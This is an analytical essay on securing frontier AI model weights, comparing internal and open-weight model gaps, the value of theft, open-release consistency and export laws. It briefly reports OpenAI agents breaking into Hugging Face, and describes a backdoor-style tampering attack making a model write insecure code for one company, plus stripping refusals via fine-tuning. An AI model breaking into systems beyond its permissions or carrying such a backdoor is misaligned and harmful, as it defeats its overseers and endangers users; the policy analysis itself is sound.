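Ten days later Anthropic published figures that give an idea of how large the difference is. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, released them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article about how to slow AI development. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the scores in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4. Three internal models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November.

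The November model was therefore 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, a bigger step than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's internal models passed 179.4 between August and September, so by November the company's best public model was two to three months behind its best internal one. Public models are in turn three to six months ahead of free ones, which puts the best internal model roughly five to nine months ahead of free models. This rough estimate assumes that the internal lead is fairly steady, and it uses data from only one company.

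Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a similar range. He writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In that passage, he doesn't say whether he counts unreleased models.

OpenAI has not published a comparable score for its internal model, but it has published the model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and longest stage of training. According to 机器之心, the loss on OpenAI's own code was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model, and 0.732 for a model still unreleased in November. A lower loss usually means a more capable model, but the difference can't be converted directly into a gap in months.

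Mills reports that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would make weight security more important, because competitors cannot distil a model whose outputs they never see. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and theft is one reason why.

#### What Anthropic gave up for better security

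Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the main purpose was to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

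EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing also mentions a delay of more than a month to strengthen safeguards against weight theft. A company can face legal action over false statements in a prospectus, so the prospectus is better evidence than an essay by the company's chief executive.

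The delay may still have set Anthropic back less than it seems. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The new internal model in November makes that plausible. Either way, Anthropic told investors that weight security slows its work when good open-weight models were already free.

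### Versions without safety training

Developers also keep versions of their models that were never trained to refuse requests, such as the "helpful-only" Muse Spark that Meta used in its tests. Stealing one would add fairly little for anyone who already has the ordinary weights and knows how to fine-tune a model.

OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss with little loss of general ability. A criminal group without the skills to do this would gain more from stealing a version with the refusals already removed.

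A company that has released a model's weights can still have good reason to guard a harmful version of that model. OpenAI kept its retrained copies of gpt-oss private, although anyone could download the original and try to retrain it the same way. Because the copies are private, others would have to do the retraining themselves, but this protection weakens as each new guide makes fine-tuning easier.

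A thief who steals the refusal-free version of an unreleased model mainly gains a stronger model than those already public. The missing safety training also saves the thief some work.

### Control over users

A developer that hosts its model can monitor customers, repair faults and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview in April had reached a hosted model, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

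There is little public evidence of how much harm this control prevents. In Meta's April tests of Muse Spark, the company's guardrails made little difference to cyber misuse, but the tests did not cover account monitoring. Companies rarely publish what their monitoring catches, partly because doing so could help people avoid it.

A developer's control over its users protects less when an equally capable model is free to download, because a banned customer can switch to that model. Control is still useful for abilities that only closed models have. It can also make users easier to identify, since some people will try a convenient hosted service before they set up their own.

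Hosting also lets a company slow distillation, by limiting how many answers a customer can collect and by hiding the model's reasoning. A thief with the weights could produce as many answers as the hardware allowed. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that American companies have recently made distillation much harder, and that Chinese developers are falling behind as a result and now have more reason to steal weights. The measured gaps don't clearly show them falling behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind in December. But the commenter is right that weights become more attractive to steal if distillation becomes harder.

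### Training methods, data and code

Someone who steals weights gets a finished model, while someone who steals the methods can use them to build later models as well. How much that is worth depends on whether progress comes mainly from better methods or from more computing power.

Kaplan argues that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from better ways to train models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single training run.

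The data he published support this view. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, at 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had equal losses but scored 130 and 140.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3, at 0.876, but scored lower, at 137.

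These comparisons somewhat overstate the value of secret methods, because reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing power. They still suggest that a competitor with a good pretrained model but a poor recipe for the later stages of training could end up well behind. Bengio and colleagues likewise found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training.

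Much of that recipe is software and data. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. They are hard to design because a mistake in the scoring can teach a model to cheat. Someone who copied the environments would benefit from the corrections Anthropic has already made.

Anthropic treats its methods as valuable, and was willing to make an independent safety assessment less convincing to protect them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR unusually deep access but kept the right to remove confidential information. It then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold anything that "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't tell from this how much the material would help a competitor, and Anthropic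 would have commercial reasons to hide it in any case.

#### What an open release gives away

An open release discloses some of a developer's know-how. Anyone who downloads the weights can see the model's architecture, because running the model requires it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, each with 128 sub-networks called experts, four of which process each token. Competitors can copy this design or test it against their own.

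Muse Spark Open revealed more, since Meta based it on a recent flagship. Competitors learned how large a model of that quality is and how little of it runs for each token, which helps them estimate Meta's serving costs. Other developers can also train on the intermediate steps that a downloaded reasoning model writes out.

The files in an open-weight release do not include the training data, the reinforcement learning environments or the settings for each stage of training. They also contain no record of failed ideas, and such a record could save a competitor many expensive experiments. A competitor could not learn from the gpt-oss weights, for example, how to repeat OpenAI's training. An open release therefore reveals most of a model's architecture but much less about how the model was trained.

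#### Why methods may outlast weights

A model's weights lose their advantage when better models come out, often within months. But a better way to filter data or design rewards can improve a developer's next several models, and a thief can combine it with their own methods.

Methods are also harder to guard than weights. Developers can make it hard to copy hundreds of gigabytes of weights by limiting how much data leaves a building, but an employee can remember an important idea and take it to another company. The hackers who broke into Mistral in May 2026 took source code and training data, but there were no reports of stolen weights.

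Methods eventually go out of date, and competitors often discover the same ones independently. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If that happens, the secrets of 2026 could lose their value much sooner than older ones did.

### Tampering

Weight security also has to prevent attackers from changing a model. Someone with the right access could retrain it slightly so that it worked normally for almost everyone but wrote insecure code whenever a request mentioned a particular company. The developer would keep selling the altered model to customers who still trusted it.

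The harm from such an attack depends on who relies on the model, not on how the model compares with free alternatives. A government office that uses ChatGPT to review software is no safer because it could have downloaded Kimi instead. Publishing other models therefore doesn't weaken this reason for security, however good they are.

Some protections against theft would not stop tampering. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Muse Spark Open takes 816 gigabytes, so a strict limit on outgoing data would slow a thief. An attacker who wants to alter the model does not need to copy anything out, and the change can be far smaller than the model. Corrupting some of the training data might be enough. Developers therefore have to control who can write to the weights and the data, keep a trustworthy record of each version, and check that they are serving the model they approved.

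A developer needs protection against tampering even for a model it plans to publish. If somebody altered the weights before the release, every downloader would receive the altered version and the developer could not recall it. After the release, users can check that their copy matches the original by comparing digital fingerprints, and outside researchers can examine the weights for signs of manipulation, whereas customers of a hosted model have to trust the developer.

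Tampering also becomes more dangerous as models do more of the work of building their successors, because an altered model could introduce flaws into the next one. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research. That threshold requires capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

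Outsiders have no good way to estimate how likely such an attack is, since a well-made one would leave the model looking normal.

### What limits a thief's gain

A thief needs hardware to run a stolen model, but a small operation doesn't need much. Two high-end Apple computers can run Muse Spark Open. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a billion tokens would cost under $5,000. The best closed models may be larger and more expensive to run, but their developers don't publish the sizes. Still, the need for hardware is unlikely to stop a criminal group that wants help with a few attacks.

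It is a much bigger obstacle for a thief who wants to use the model as a research workforce. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

A thief with as much research labour as the victim, but only a tenth of the computing power for experiments, would make 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, as much progress. If stolen AI models do all the research and the thief can run only a tenth as many copies, labour also falls to a tenth, and progress falls to 10%. The exponents are assumptions, so these figures are rough.

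METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, because the company probably also expanded the computing power available to its researchers. If he is right, a stolen model would speed up the thief's research less than METR's figure suggests, unless the thief also had a lot of computing power.

Stolen methods have a similar limit. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A group that can only do small training runs could steal such a technique and gain little from it.

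A state or a large company would not have that problem. The roughly 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations used for gpt-oss-120b would have cost about $4.2 million to $8.4 million at cloud prices. At the same rate, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $90 million to $170 million, before any experiments. Many governments could afford this if they could get the chips. In a LessWrong comment, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that governments could no longer contain dangerous methods by monitoring only the largest computing clusters. A commenter points out in reply that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, and that the Mythos and Fable models may well have used more computing.

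A thief also misses the developer's later updates. This matters to a competitor, who would have to steal again or improve the model alone. It matters less to someone planning an attack, because many updates fix weaknesses the attacker would prefer to keep.

Stolen weights quickly fall behind the victim's newest models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, and that the acceleration began in April 2024. Anthropic's best internal model improved by 10.5 points between August and November 2026, so a thief who took the August version would have been that far behind by November.

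On the estimate above, open-weight models would take about five to nine months to match a stolen internal model. If AI speeds up research mainly inside the closed companies, they could take longer, and the stolen weights would keep their advantage over open-weight models even while falling further behind the frontier. A lead of a few months might be enough for a state to find flaws in another country's networks before anyone else could.

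An open release affects the risk of public misuse differently from the risk that a rival takes the lead. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, writes that he mainly fears authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States has, and that it is irrelevant whether they publish the weights. He also calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Someone who shares his fear of a rival's lead will care most about protecting internal models and training methods, and open releases have given away little of either.

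The table compares each asset with the three claims for weight security: that theft enables misuse, that it gives a rival a lead, and that it destroys a commercial asset.

| Asset | Does an open release reduce its value? | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of public closed models | Yes, if the release brings free models closer | All three |
| Unreleased models | Only slightly while free models remain months behind | All three, above all a rival's lead |
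| Versions without safety training | Yes for a published model; hardly for a stronger secret one | Misuse |
| Monitoring, repairs and withdrawal of access | Partly, because blocked users can switch to a free model | Misuse; commercial asset, by slowing distillation |
| Model architecture | Yes, if the secret model has a similar design | Rival's lead; commercial asset |
| Training methods, data and code | Slightly | Rival's lead; commercial asset |
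| Integrity of a model in use | No | None directly, since all three concern theft |

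## Is it inconsistent to publish one model and guard the next?

Meta, OpenAI and Google describe the theft of their best weights as dangerous, yet they publish the weights of other models. Some critics doubt that the companies mean what they say, some think guarding the best weights achieves too little, and some think the releases make true warnings harder to believe. They usually make these points in passing, so the numbered steps below are reconstructions of their arguments.

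### The companies don't believe their own warnings

1. A company that thought the theft of its best model could cause a catastrophe would not publish a model of nearly the same ability.
2. Meta, OpenAI and Google publish models that are a few months to about a year behind the ones they guard.
3. So they don't really expect a catastrophe, and they guard their best models for another reason, most likely money.

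Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, comes close to this view. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic oppose open models for financial reasons, since free competitors threaten their valuations. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, is just as suspicious of those who support open models. Nvidia, for example, benefits when many companies train models and none is big enough to design its own chips. But he doesn't conclude that the safety reasons are false. He writes that a closed model's protections can fail, but that a pistol locked in a cabinet is still safer than one left lying out.

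The blogger thezvi criticises OpenAI on safety grounds. In his account, the company gave in to pressure and published gpt-oss even though it recognised that open release is "an inherently dangerous thing to do". If so, OpenAI acted against a warning it believed, which is a different fault from insincerity.

A company would guard a valuable model whether or not it expected a catastrophe, so guarding one is poor evidence of what the company believes about the danger. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI said it offered GPT-3 only through an API in 2020 partly because selling access helped pay for its research and safety work. The accusation therefore depends on premise 1, which is false if danger rises sharply between the published model and the guarded one.

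### Guarding buys too little

1. Weight security protects the public only while a stolen model can do something that a free model can't.
2. Free models reach the level of a guarded model within months.
3. The stronger kinds of security are expensive and take years to build.
4. So a company pays a high price to protect a few months' difference.

Mark Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, gave a more pessimistic version, arguing that closed weights would not stay secret even for those months. He wrote that America's adversaries are great at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies are far from making it harder (quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*). He concluded that closing the models would not keep them from China and would disadvantage US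 allies and smaller organisations.

Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, compared this essay with one that OpenAI's Sam Altman published the same month. Altman thought the United States and its allies could still protect their AI from Chinese hackers. Zuckerberg assumed the hackers had already got in, and he wanted to stay ahead by moving faster. Chavez noted that each view suited its author's business. OpenAI earned its money by selling access to models, while Meta mainly used models in its own products and didn't want to depend on a supplier.

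Zuckerberg's argument works only if theft stays easy no matter how much companies spend on security. His own wording suggests it doesn't have to, because companies that are far from making theft difficult could do more. His premises support better security about as well as they support open release.

A July 2026 open letter in favour of open weights has the same weakness. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes the letter's warning that closed models "can be breached" and counts 235 signatories, with OpenAI among the later ones. The risk of a breach is a fair reason not to rely on closed models alone, but it is also a reason to protect them better.

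#### Zuckerberg's balance of power

By August 2026 Zuckerberg had a different argument. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he bases safety on a balance of power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would become fairer. Similarly, he expects that a single owner of a superhuman AI hacker could break into almost any system, whereas wide access would let people find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He adds that police and armed forces would have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is leading laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves".

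On this theory, theft is more dangerous than publication, because a thief who keeps the weights secret gains an advantage nobody else has. Meta can therefore publish Muse Spark Open and guard Muse Wonder without contradicting Zuckerberg. The theory favours giving many people access, which Meta can do by hosting Wonder, but it gives Meta little safety reason to keep the weights closed.

The essay also contains a reply to the objection that guarding a model gains only months. Zuckerberg agrees that competitors copy innovations within months, but says that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He means an advantage over commercial competitors and rival countries, so his point is a better argument for guarding trade secrets than for guarding models to prevent crime.

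Zuckerberg used to think that advantage was smaller. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his 2024 essay as saying that open-sourcing any given model "isn't giving away a massive advantage". A year later he told investors that publishing very large models might mainly help competitors, since few others could run them. In the same answer he mentioned safety concerns about superintelligence. Meta has given both commercial and safety reasons for holding models back, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

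### Nobody will believe the next warning

1. Outsiders can't check most of what a company knows about its models, so they judge its warnings partly by its conduct and its record.
2. Developers have warned about models and later published them, or seen others publish equally good ones, without an obvious disaster.
3. Outsiders therefore discount the next warning, even if it is correct.

This could happen to a sincere company. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Lambert points to the record of past warnings. "We've been here before", he writes, recalling the alarm when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. According to a summary by 4o4 AI, he also cites the alarm around GPT-4 in 2023 and concedes that the Mythos case was more nuanced. Lambert was criticizing the campaign against open models, not spending on security,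 but the arguments for both rest on similar warnings.

The two earlier alarms do look mistaken, or at least premature. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages and released the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. Secrecy can't explain the lack of harm since then, because anyone could download the model. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights closed, but free models overtook it. Epoch AI scores the original GPT-4 at 126 on its index and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 at 142, so people have had free models well above GPT-4's level for at least a year and a half.

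However, false alarms about weak models are poor evidence about strong ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which researchers at Dream say the attackers used open-source AI agents.

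Outside testing can partly replace trust in the companies. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. Officials who doubt OpenAI's warnings can use that finding instead. A company can also say before testing which score would stop a release, as METR wanted OpenAI to do for gpt-oss.

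### Danger may begin at a threshold

Small improvements in ability can produce large increases in danger. Suppose that an attack has ten steps, that every step must succeed, and that a model gets an amateur through each step 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability:

0.80^10 ≈ 0.11

If the next model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, the figure becomes:

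0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

These numbers are invented, but many real tasks have this structure. A company could publish the first model and still believe the second was far too dangerous to lose, so the releases alone do not show that it is insincere.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, considers where the line between models to publish and models to guard might be. It estimates that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and the essay supposes that such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give an average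 of 30,000 deaths a year, so an estimate of 100,000 needs an increase of about 0.3 points, or some pandemics deadlier than COVID-19.

The essay nonetheless concludes that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. Its main concern is that AI systems could take control from humans, which it gives a roughly 30% chance, and it predicts that open weights would help outside safety researchers and make the public more aware of this danger. It would end open releases later, once models make algorithmic progress perhaps 1.5 times as fast or can copy and sustain themselves without human help. The benefits are much too uncertain to support the essay's conclusion. A commenter objects that safety researchers had barely used the largest DeepSeek models and mostly worked with small ones. Still, the essay shows that someone can accept an open release they expect to cause many deaths and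 also want the next model guarded.

A company may also need separate thresholds for hosting a model and for publishing it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the threshold should be lower for open-weight models. A published model reaches every kind of user at once, and a skilled team can remove its safeguards and republish it for people who could not have removed them themselves. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in higher thresholds. With two thresholds, some models would be safe enough to host but not to publish, and a company could consistently guard those while publishing others.

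The argument that a company need only guard models above a danger threshold fails when an open-weight model is already above it. If a company guards a model because it can write working attacks on browsers, it prevents little misuse while anyone can download GLM-5.3, which can write them too. The company would need to name a more dangerous ability that open-weight models still lack. That is becoming harder in hacking, since the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's December tests.

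The reply also won't persuade anyone who can't find out where the developer draws the line. If a company publishes its second-best model each time it builds a better one, outsiders can't tell whether its releases are decided by a safety threshold or by its product cycle.

### Marginal risk applies to theft too

Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, because people could already do similar harm without it. Ben Brooks used this idea to argue for more openness in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He thought companies were converging on "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge" without good evidence that frontier models were dangerous. He wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that society could also stop attacks at other points, such as by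 fixing software or controlling the ingredients of weapons.

The same comparison applies to stolen weights:

added harm from publishing = harm possible with the published model − harm already possible

added harm from theft = harm possible with the stolen model − harm already possible

If strong free models make it nearly harmless to publish a model, they also leave a thief little to gain from stealing one of the same ability. A company would be inconsistent if it cited free Chinese models to justify a release and then ignored them when it described the danger of theft.

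OpenAI doesn't obviously make this mistake. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do, so the theft of an equally capable model would have added little danger. That finding doesn't extend to the much stronger models that OpenAI guards. Google's rules use the same comparison to set security, letting the company relax it when public models are about as capable as its own.

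Publication gives a model to everyone, including defenders, while theft may give it to one group that wants to cause harm. A model whose release adds little harm on average could therefore have done more if a single attacker had secretly obtained the weights a few months earlier.

Marginal risk is also hard to measure. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. A comparison on release day can miss later harm, because people retrain the model and connect it to new tools. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes.

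Brooks's evidence is also dated, because he wrote more than a year before GLM-5.3 produced the Firefox attacks. His claim about negligible advantages is now hard to defend for hacking. He set his standard for laws that restrict open models, so a company guarding its own weights doesn't have to meet it. The company would have to meet it if it asked legislators to make its competitors guard theirs.

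### An owner can choose what to publish

A developer that publishes a model decides which version to release, when to release it and what to remove first. A thief can take the newest model on the day it finishes training, or a version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. A developer can therefore consistently object to losing control of one model while publishing another, but the distinction matters only if its choices about release have lasting effects.

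Training a model to refuse dangerous requests often has no lasting effect. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed. Tse and colleagues say that an attacker who retrains a model to remove its safeguards doesn't have to collect harmful examples, because the model can write them.

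Removing dangerous material before training gives more lasting protection than correcting the model afterwards. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which models that had never seen the material resisted harmful retraining far better than corrected models, with no loss on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. A developer can filter the data for a model it plans to publish, as OpenAI partly did for gpt-oss, but it can't easily remove the material from a flagship model it has already trained.

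Guarding its weights lets a developer choose when to publish them, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. Z.ai first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. It then widened access and opened an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety tests, as Tse and colleagues describe. If someone had stolen the weights in the first week, this staged release would have been pointless. Even a developer that intends to publish all its weights therefore has to guard them until it does.

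Owners don't always use their control over a model's release well. They can set a release date for commercial reasons and then leave the safety team to justify it, as may have happened with Muse Spark Open.

Owning a model also does not guarantee control over it. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, probably while staff are testing a new model. He cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and considers open weights the mildest of the risks. If he is right, protecting against outside thieves does not address the greater danger, though limits on what can leave a network might also help contain a model.

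### A delay gives defenders time

In August 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that even if open-weight models eventually catch up with closed ones, the months before they do may be useful. He puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open-weight model and expects that lead to continue. If companies had made their own models safe but an open-weight one became dangerous, the closed models would have six months to warn people, prepare and plan. Guarding the best model and tolerating the open-weight one would then be part of the same strategy.

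Alexander makes this argument about AI systems that escape human control. He finds human misuse more troubling, and there he relies on people reacting to an early, limited disaster. He expects criminals with free models to cause billions of dollars in damage, after which governments would ban such models. He notes that most biological attacks by terrorists have killed nobody, and that AI would make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would serve as the warning. But he admits that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt one before AI makes them far deadlier.

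A ban on open-weight releases after a first disaster could stop developers from publishing new models, but it could not recall those people had already downloaded. Waiting for such a warning therefore works only if the models already released by then are not capable of causing a much worse disaster.

The UK's AISI applies the idea of lead time to hacking. It says the gap gives defenders who can use the best closed models time to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. People disagree about whether defenders can use that time. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who used GLM-5.2 in his company's defence against OpenAI's agents, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware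 gang can change its methods within a week, while a hospital needs longer.

The Firefox result supports Papadatos. GLM-5.3 worked from fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and those fixes revealed where the weaknesses were. Six months of warning helps only the people who install the fixes within that time. Hospitals and small companies with old equipment may gain very little.

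Defenders could have more time to prepare if companies gave them access to models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic often take months to release a model, as Lambert notes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Zuckerberg suggests giving the US government unfinished versions of new models so that its engineers can find and repair weaknesses early. This would help, but if the government received the weights, there would be more copies to guard.

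Theft of a closed model removes the warning that defenders would otherwise get before open models catch up, especially if nobody notices the theft. Defenders would plan for a threat six months away while an attacker was already using the model. Anyone who accepts open models because closed ones provide this warning therefore has a strong reason to want the closed ones guarded.

### How much lead does security protect?

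A simple calculation shows how the value of security depends on the open–closed gap. The inputs are invented for illustration. Suppose that better security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%, and that a thief gains the full lead of the guarded model over the best free one. The lead that security protects in an average year is then:

(reduction in the chance of theft) × (gap in months)

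With a gap of 10 months, this is 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 months a year. If the gap shrinks to 4.4 months, it falls to 0.08 × 4.4 ≈ 0.35 months a year.

The security costs the same in both cases. To be worth as much as before, each month of lead must have become more valuable by a factor of:

10 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 2.3

The factor depends only on how much the gap has shrunk. The chance of theft cancels out of this ratio, so the factor would be the same if security cut that chance from 50% to 10%.

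The invented probabilities can be combined with measured gaps between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares the two on 17 benchmarks. For each score, it measures the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. The gap is 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions developers can't easily train on, and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can lower the models' scores.

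| Measure of the gap | Gap in months | Lead protected each year, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 | 0.48 to 0.56 |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | 0.32 to 0.48 |
| Mozilla's task lengths | 4.4 | 0.35 |
| Raschka's December comparison | 3 | 0.24 |

The choice of benchmark can therefore change the estimated value of the same security more than threefold. Someone arguing that guarding the weights is pointless can cite the last row, and a security team can cite the first.

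A month of lead may well have become more valuable. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had been rising almost twice as fast as before, so a month now represents nearly twice as much progress by that measure. That would account for most of the required factor of 2.3. But harm doesn't necessarily rise in step with benchmark scores. If the guarded model can do something catastrophic that the published one can't, a lead of 4.4 months may be all an attacker needs. Even a 10-month lead would add little danger if neither model can.

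The calculation also overstates the benefit of security because it ignores the time a thief needs to set up a stolen model. If setup takes two months, the useful lead falls from 10 months to 8 in the first case and from 4.4 to 2.4 in the second. Security then protects 0.64 months a year in the first case and 0.19 in the second, so each month in the second case must be worth 3.3 times as much for security to provide the same benefit. As the gap narrows, setup time takes up a larger share of the thief's lead.

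### Whose open model sets the gap?

This calculation depends on the gap between the guarded model and the best free model from any developer. A company's own release narrows that gap only if the new model is better than everything people can already download.

Suppose the best free model is four months behind a company's guarded one. With the same invented probabilities, security protects 0.32 months of lead a year. If the company publishes a model eight months behind its guarded one, a thief still gains four months, and the value of security stays the same. If it publishes one only three months behind, a thief gains three months, and the value of security falls by a quarter, to 0.24 months a year.

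Both gpt-oss-120b and Muse Spark Open belong to the first case, because better Chinese models were already free to download when they came out. Neither release gave attackers less reason to steal OpenAI's or Meta's guarded models for their general ability. But a release can lead in one respect without leading overall, for instance by being easier to run on cheap hardware, and guarding would then be less valuable against attackers who care about that.

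Meta's older releases may have had a larger effect. *How far behind are open models?* repeats its analysis with only Chinese open models. The results are nearly the same back to Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but before that the gap between open and closed models is notably larger. The most capable open models at that time therefore came from developers outside China, and Meta was one of the most important of them. Meta had no stronger closed model of its own to protect, so its releases mostly reduced the value of guarding weights at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

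The company that publishes the best free model makes weight security less valuable for every developer of closed models, whatever those developers publish. In December 2026 that company was Moonshot. Even if OpenAI could delete every copy of gpt-oss, its guarded models would be no more valuable to a thief, because Moonshot's model would still be free.

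## Which laws make weight security depend on what is already public?

Few thieves would bother to steal a model weaker than one they can download for free. Regulators in the United States and the European Union each wrote exemptions based on this reasoning, so one company's open release could reduce what the law required of its competitors. The American exemption was part of an export rule that the government never enforced and has since repealed, but the European one still applies. California's law has no such exemption. China has proposed export controls that leave out technology already available through open releases.

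| Rule | When a developer publishes its own model | When someone else publishes a stronger model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule | The model needs no export licence | Some closed models no longer need a licence | Repealed |
| EU Code of Practice | The duty to guard its weights ends | The duty ends for weaker models | Applies to companies that signed |
| California's SB 53 | The duty ends, because the weights are no longer unreleased | The law doesn't change, but a company's own rules may | In force |
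| China's draft export controls | Technology that is already public is exempt | No such exemption reported | Draft |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, already restricted exports of advanced chips. The new rule also required a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It covered models trained in other countries too, if they were trained on chips made with US technology.

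The bureau would normally refuse these licences, except for 18 close partners of the United States. Companies based in the United States or those places could store weights in most other countries without a licence, but only if they took specified security measures. The rule therefore set security standards for weights held abroad, but not for weights that stayed in the United States.

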